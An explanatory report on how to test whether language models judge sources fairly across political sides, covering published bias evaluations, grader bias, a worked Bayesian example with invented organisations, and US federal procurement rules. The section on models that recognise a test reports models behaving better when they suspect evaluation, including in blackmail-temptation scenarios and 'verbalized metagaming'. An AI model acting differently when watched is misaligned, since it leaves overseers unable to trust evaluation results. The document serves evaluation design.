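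### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests measure

Both companies publish tests of political bias, but neither test measures how a model judges sources. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for help with the same topic from opposing sides, such as the Democratic and Republican approaches to healthcare. A Claude model then grades whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 percent for Grok 4, 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4.

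Anthropic still used this test in September 2026, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported a score of 98.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) says Anthropic reported 99 percent in October for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot, a site run by machines, tried 36 pairs of its own on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a grader from outside Anthropic found them even-handed on 34 to 36. That is too few pairs to confirm a 99 percent score, because a model that was even-handed 95 percent of the time would have about a 16 percent chance of passing all 36.

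OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions. Each of 100 topics appears in five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 scores the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason.

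The GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions made the models less neutral than charged conservative ones did.

These tests change the politics of the user's request, whereas a test of source evaluation has to change the name on a document. OpenAI said it left out web search because separate systems retrieve and select sources. Anthropic's test comes a little closer, because some of its requests are for research that supports a position. A model that distrusted one side's institutes might offer weaker evidence for that side and lose points, but so might a model that knew less of that side's research.

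Anthropic has published its prompts and instructions to graders, so a tester could adapt them by replacing each pair of requests with two copies of the same document, each attributed to a different source.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests tempted the model to commit blackmail and other crimes, and it often said it might be in a test. Because the tests were variants of only three scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model had recognised many of the others without saying so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning in which a model considers how it will be graded or rewarded.

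A request to rate an argument from 0 to 1 under an activist group's name looks more like a test of bias than an ordinary political question. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analyses 250,000 conversations, reports that people more often asked Claude where candidates stood on an issue than whom or what to vote for. The tester should therefore add some realistic tasks. For example, a user could upload two reports with conflicting estimates of what a tax would cost and ask for a one-page briefing. Swapping the names on the reports would show whether the names affect which estimate the model puts first or how many warnings it adds to each. Such tasks also test how the model uses a source, which may not match its stated opinion of it.

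If the model's reasoning is visible, the tester can search it for remarks about being tested and report how often they occur under each name. Deleting the answers whose reasoning contains such remarks would be risky, because the names that prompt them most often would lose the most data. The model may also notice the test without mentioning it. Identical ratings under every name don't prove that it noticed, since it may have ignored the names.

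### Graders that share the bias

Numerical ratings and true-or-false answers need no grader, but briefings do, and testers often use another model to grade them. If that model shares the tested model's bias against certain sources, it may not penalize a briefing that plays down their figures.

A grader from another company helps only if its biases are different. CITP used one grader from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. When Anthropic compared graders for its own test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of individual cases, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. The higher agreement could mean that the models graded more carefully or that they shared the same biases. Yang and Menczer found that models' ratings of news outlets were much closer to one another than to experts' ratings.

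Disagreements between graders can be informative. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that its two graders' scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5, one of the graders, sometimes passed a pair of answers when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

The simplest protection is to replace the organisations' names with "Source 1" and "Source 2" before grading, so the names can't affect the scores. The arguments could still reveal which side a source is on, so the tester should also check the grader on pairs of mirrored answers, written to favour each side equally strongly. CITP's graders scored each answer from −3, which favours Democrats, to +3, which favours Republicans, so a fair grader's scores for two mirrored answers should add up to zero. If it gives +2 to the pro-Republican answer and −1 to its mirror image, the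 sum is +1, which means its scores are on average half a point too far towards the Republican end. The result from one pair could be due to chance, so the tester needs a few dozen. The answers in a pair might also not be equally partisan, so people from both parties should confirm that they match.

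## How one procedure would handle very different sources

A test can show that a model treats sources unequally, but a developer who wants to fix the problem needs a better method for the model to follow. Loi's principle is that the reasoning stays the same and only the facts about each source vary. He doesn't turn it into a step-by-step procedure, but a developer could do so with seven fixed questions:

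1. What exactly is the source claiming? "The wage rise cost jobs" could mean that employment fell, that it grew more slowly, or that employers cut hours.
2. Which parts can the model check for itself?
3. Who is making the claim, and did they really make it?
4. How could the source know, and how accurate has it been on claims of this kind?
5. What does the source gain or lose by saying this?
6. What do independent sources say? Four organisations that cite the same survey count as one source.
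7. How sure should the conclusion be, and what would change it?

The model should answer the second question before it looks at the source, so the source's name can't influence its view of the argument. If it can check the whole claim, it can skip the next three questions.

Chatbots sometimes address the third question unprompted. Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president. ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. This information is useful, provided that the model would check the origin of a number that favored the other side just as carefully.

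### Which facts may count

| Fact | May it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on earlier claims of the same kind | Yes | Shows how much the source's word is worth |
| Access to the evidence | Yes | Shows whether the source could know |
| Funding and other interests | Yes | May give the source a reason to mislead |
| Positions the source has published | Yes | Show whether the claim is surprising |
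| Political side alone | No | Says nothing definite about this claim |
| The user's presumed politics | No | Has no bearing on whether the claim is true |

The same rule has to cover a union's donation to a campaign and a restaurant chain's donation to an institute. For news sites, some of the relevant facts are already in one place, since NewsGuard says its labels report a site's ownership, financing, credibility practices and history.

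Excluding political side makes a model slightly less accurate about unfamiliar sources. If the only information available is that an institute is conservative, a model could reasonably predict that the institute opposes a higher minimum wage, and the prediction would often be right. But the model would then make the same prediction about every conservative institute, including those that support the increase. Loi therefore wants expected positions to rest on documented commitments, which avoids penalising organisations for views they don't hold.

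The user's politics can affect which terms the model explains or which objections it answers, but shouldn't affect how reliable it rates a payroll survey.

### Splitting a report into checked and trusted parts

Suppose the state of Westmark (invented, like all the organisations and figures in this example) raises its minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour. An organisation claims in a report that the increase eliminated 3,000 restaurant jobs in its first year.

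| What the report says | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant employment in Westmark fell from 100,000 to 96,000 | Checks official statistics | Correct |
| It fell by 1 percent in neighbouring Eastmark, which kept its old minimum wage | Checks official statistics | Correct |
| At Eastmark's rate, Westmark would have lost 1,000 jobs, so the increase cost the other 3,000 | Checks the arithmetic | Correct if the states would otherwise have changed alike |
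| The two states would otherwise have changed alike | Compares earlier years | Plausible but uncertain |
| Unpublished payroll records from 400 restaurants show that those with the lowest wages cut the most jobs | Considers the source | Depends on who is reporting it |

The first four results are the same whoever published the report. The payroll records matter because they could distinguish the effect of the wage increase from other causes, such as a bad tourist season, which would probably have hurt well-paying restaurants too. Only the source has seen the records, so the model has to decide how much to trust what the source says about them.

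Loi wants the model to show this split to the user, who can then challenge it. A user might know, for example, that the state's tax office holds the same payroll data. The model could then check the last row instead of trusting it.

The model should also explain how much depends on the evidence it has taken on trust, which here is the payroll records. The estimate of 3,000 comes entirely from public figures, so it would still hold if those records were wrong, but the case for blaming the wage increase would be weaker.

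### One claim from four sources

Suppose the public data and two university studies that disagree leave the model 50 percent sure that the increase led to job losses. How much the payroll evidence should add depends on which of four organisations published the report.

Three of them have described their own unpublished payroll surveys after 40 earlier wage increases in other states. Researchers later obtained complete records and found that restaurants had cut jobs because of the increase in 20 of the 40 cases.

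| | Alder Institute | Granite Institute | Westmark Restaurant Association | Westmark Living Wage Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Progressive institute | Conservative institute | Employers' association | Workers' campaign |
| Attribution | Report is on its website | Report is on its website | Report is on its website | Report is on its website |
| Access to payrolls | Contract with a payroll company | Contract with a payroll company | Members supply them | Not explained |
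| Reported job cuts when they happened | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | No record |
| Reported job cuts when none happened | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 16 of 20 | No record |
| Published position on the increase | For | Against | Against | For |
| Main funding | Foundations and unions | Foundations and companies | Member restaurants | Unions and small donors |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 3 | 1.2 | 1 to 5 |
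| Belief that the increase cost jobs | 91% | 75% | 54% | 50% to 83% |

For the first three, the likelihood ratio used in Bayes' rule is how often the source reports job cuts when they happened, divided by how often it reports them when they didn't. The Restaurant Association's report adds little because the group reported job cuts after 16 of the 20 increases that caused none. The calculation doesn't use the fact that it is an employers' group. The Alder Institute missed half of the real job cuts, but it rarely reported cuts that hadn't happened, so its report deserves a lot of weight.

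The Living Wage Campaign has no track record, so the model has to rely on other facts about it. The group campaigned for the wage increase and would embarrass itself by reporting that the increase led to job losses, which is a reason to believe the report. But it hasn't explained how a workers' group got the payrolls of 400 restaurants. The model should give a range and tell the user that an explanation would narrow it.

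Funding doesn't appear in the calculation for the other three because their records already reflect it. If restaurant owners' money makes the association exaggerate job losses, that is part of why it was wrong 16 times, and deducting more for funding would count the same problem twice. Funding would matter separately if it had changed, for instance if the Granite Institute had recently accepted a large gift from a restaurant chain.

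The same records give different results if the source reports that its payroll survey found no job cuts:

| Source | Belief after it reports job cuts | Belief in no job cuts after it reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Institute | 91% | 66% |
| Granite Institute | 75% | 88% |
| Westmark Restaurant Association | 54% | 80% |

The progressive institute is more convincing when it reports job cuts, and the conservative institute and the employers are more convincing when they report none. The model can reach this result without a rule about politics.

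Real records are rarely this good. Even with 40 cases, one more false report of job cuts from the Alder Institute would halve its ratio to 5 and lower the model's belief from 91 to 83 percent. Economists who disagree about how to measure job losses would also disagree about which reports were right. So a model should present such figures as rough estimates, and often just say that one source's report is much stronger evidence than another's.

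### Swapping the names and the facts

A tester can check whether the model's conclusions really follow from the facts in the table:

- **Swap the names.** The Granite Institute now has the record of 10 and 1, and the Alder Institute the record of 18 and 6. Belief should be 91 percent for Granite and 75 percent for Alder.
- **Change only the political label.** If the Alder Institute becomes conservative and nothing else changes, the result should stay at 91 percent.
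- **Change only the record.** If the Restaurant Association gets the Alder Institute's record, belief should rise from 54 to 91 percent.

A model that ignored all the facts and always answered 50 percent would treat the names and labels equally, so it would do well on a test of the names alone. It would fail the third check.

The Living Wage Campaign has no record to swap, so it needs a counterpart. This could be a new employers' group that opposed the wage increase, now reports that the increase eliminated no jobs, and doesn't explain how it got its payroll data. The model should give that group's claim the same ratio, 1 to 5.

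### Hiding the source and using a rubric

Deleting the source's name, as the University of Zurich recommends, works well for the second question in the procedure, but the model needs information about the source to answer the next three.

A developer could avoid this by splitting the work between two programs. The first looks up the source's record, access, funding and published positions, and the second judges the claim from those facts without seeing the source's name. The second program would receive the fact that "Source A" reported job cuts in 6 of 20 cases where there were none, but not that Source A is conservative. A union's funding or a report's wording could still reveal the source's identity. The first program could also be biased, for example by searching harder for one side's mistakes.

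A rubric, or list of separate scores, makes the model answer every question. The university's rubric has four scores, all about the text, so it doesn't cover how much to trust unpublished payroll records. A model biased against a source could also give it four low scores instead of one.

A rubric for the whole procedure would also need fields for the source. Each entry would need a supporting document, and "unknown" would have to be a permitted answer, because otherwise a model might invent a track record. Still, because a rubric requires specific information, it is more promising than telling a model to ignore its preconceptions, which did little in the experiment by Khan and colleagues.

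### Reliability ratings in search and on the screen

A chatbot can also use reliability when it chooses what to read. A simple version ranks each page by:

**score = relevance × reliability**

Suppose a national newspaper's article has a relevance of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.95, which multiply to a score of 0.57. A small local paper's article has a relevance of 0.9, but nobody has rated the paper. The local article scores 0.45 and ranks lower if the developer gives unrated sites a reliability of 0.5, but it scores 0.63 and ranks higher if the developer gives them the average for rated sites, say 0.7. The default for unrated sites can therefore matter more than the ratings, and users rarely know what it is.

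NewsGuard's own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, has the strictest default. NewsGuard (2026) announced in June that the chatbot draws only on 12,000 publishers that the company's journalists have vetted, and that the company pays those publishers for the work the chatbot cites. NewsGuard says this keeps out Russian and Chinese hoaxes. It should keep out many of them, but it also excludes honest publishers that nobody has rated. Think tanks, trade associations and campaign groups mostly aren't news publishers, so a chatbot like this would usually draw on press coverage of their reports. Any bias in how journalists choose and describe those reports would carry over into its answers.

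Labels inform the reader about a chatbot's sources without changing which sources it chooses. In May, NewsGuard (2026) added such labels to ChatGPT and Gemini through its browser extension. If ChatGPT cites TASS, the Russian state news agency, the reader sees a score of 15 out of 100 and advice to "proceed with maximum caution".

The label is added after the chatbot has written its answer, so it can't correct a sentence that relied too heavily on TASS. It also rates the whole publication, whereas the procedure involves judging accuracy on a particular kind of claim. In its announcement, NewsGuard reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79 percent of the time in its tests, but it gives no evidence that labels help readers judge the answers better. A reader who thinks NewsGuard is biased may ignore its labels, as conservatives partly did with another company's bias labels in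 the experiment by Hoq and colleagues.

### What developers' guidelines say

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic trains the model on it. It says the company generally prefers good judgement to strict rules and decision procedures, because rules can't anticipate every situation. It also lists the advantages of rules, which are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. According to the document, rules make most sense when errors would have severe consequences, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation.

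Judging sources seems to meet the last two conditions. Models have rated the same argument differently when the name attached to it changed, and organisations have a strong incentive to learn what makes a chatbot rate them as reliable. The seven questions are a compromise because they specify what a model must consider but leave it to judge the answers.

The constitution calls for "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, quotes this phrase and complains that the constitution does little to explain how Claude decides which websites are unreliable. The group has an interest in the dispute, but it is right that the phrase doesn't supply a standard. Its further claim that Claude favours left-wing sources would need a test that changes only the source's name.

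*Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a principle in OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, called "Seek the truth together", under which models should avoid steering users with an agenda and be objective by default. Like Anthropic's aim of political even-handedness, this principle sets a goal for the answer but doesn't settle how much weight to give an employers' association's payroll survey. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the document is partly a target, not a claim that models already behave this way perfectly, so their behavior still needs to be tested.

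### What US federal buyers require

The American government has rules on political neutrality for the language models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in federal agencies. That December, the director of the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply it. As Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, explains, the order has two principles:

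- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The memo has no rule for deciding which information is reliable or how to weigh one source against another. It does let agencies ask for things that would help an auditor, including features that make a model cite its sources, the instructions the model follows when reliable information conflicts, and the results of bias tests that use pairs of political prompts. An agency could also ask for a test that swaps the sources' names.

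Agencies had until March 2026 to update their buying procedures. In a May letter, the Department of Energy (2026) applied the principles to its own purchases. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products and services for much of the government, has since softened its own contract language. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. It also required systems that search for information to cite their sources in full, with direct links and relevant excerpts. An auditor could then see which pages a model used, but not which ones it rejected.

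Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft kept the two principles but dropped the reference to diversity. The final version took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on building in partisan judgements. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the models must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

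The government may still test a model for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The government is also a source, so an agency could mark a model down for doubting official figures, even if the model doubted everyone else's on the same grounds. Publishing the tests would make that easier to detect. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that a formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

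### Guessing what a source believes

A model can follow the procedure and still rely on stereotypes about sources. Suppose it assumes that the Living Wage Campaign has always denied that higher wages eliminate jobs. It would then treat the campaign's report of 3,000 lost jobs as an admission against the campaign's own interest and give it extra credit. But if the campaign had published a leaflet before the increase accepting that some jobs would go, it conceded little new in the report, and the extra credit is undeserved.

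Stereotypes can therefore make a model trust a source too much or too little. In either case, the model should leave the field blank if it can't find a document that shows the source's position.

### False balance

A model can apply the same questions to every source without giving every source the same space. If six independent payroll studies found job losses and one small survey found none, an answer that gave each side a paragraph would mislead the reader, even if the model had assessed all seven studies fairly. The same split would be just as misleading if the six studies had found no losses and the survey had found some.

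Pressure to look neutral may still lead a model to do this, especially if a developer or a government scores it on how similarly it treats the two sides. The model can avoid the problem by separating factual questions from questions of value. The number of jobs lost in Westmark is a factual question, so the model should give each estimate as much space as the evidence warrants. Whether higher pay for most workers justifies those losses depends on values, so the model has good reason to present both sides at similar length.

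### Sources with no record

New and small organisations are the hardest to treat fairly. Suppose that fact-checkers have examined only two of the Living Wage Campaign's claims and found both correct. A score of 100 percent would be absurdly generous, and refusing to use the campaign at all would favour organisations that have been around for decades. One common solution is to start from the average for similar organisations and move towards the source's own record as evidence accumulates:

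**estimated accuracy = (correct claims + 10 × group average) / (claims checked + 10)**

If the group average is 70 percent, the campaign's estimate is (2 + 7)/(2 + 10), or 75 percent. If it later gets 38 of 40 claims right, the estimate rises to 90 percent. The 10 sets how quickly the source's own record outweighs the group average.

The choice of comparison group could reintroduce political bias. If the developer compares the campaign with "activist groups", the campaign is judged by the reputation of everyone the developer puts in that category. A group such as "organisations under two years old that publish surveys" is defined only by admissible facts and would also include a new employers' lobby.

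Dishonest sources can exploit generous treatment of newcomers. The Alaska Independent, one of the partisan sites in NewsGuard's election audit, had existed for only a few months, and someone who wanted to escape a bad record could start another site. When a source has no record, the model should therefore be less certain about it and more inclined to check who owns and funds it.

An honest new source can also earn trust before it has a long track record. If the Living Wage Campaign published its payroll data with the restaurants' names removed, other people could compare the data with official figures and rely much less on the campaign's word.
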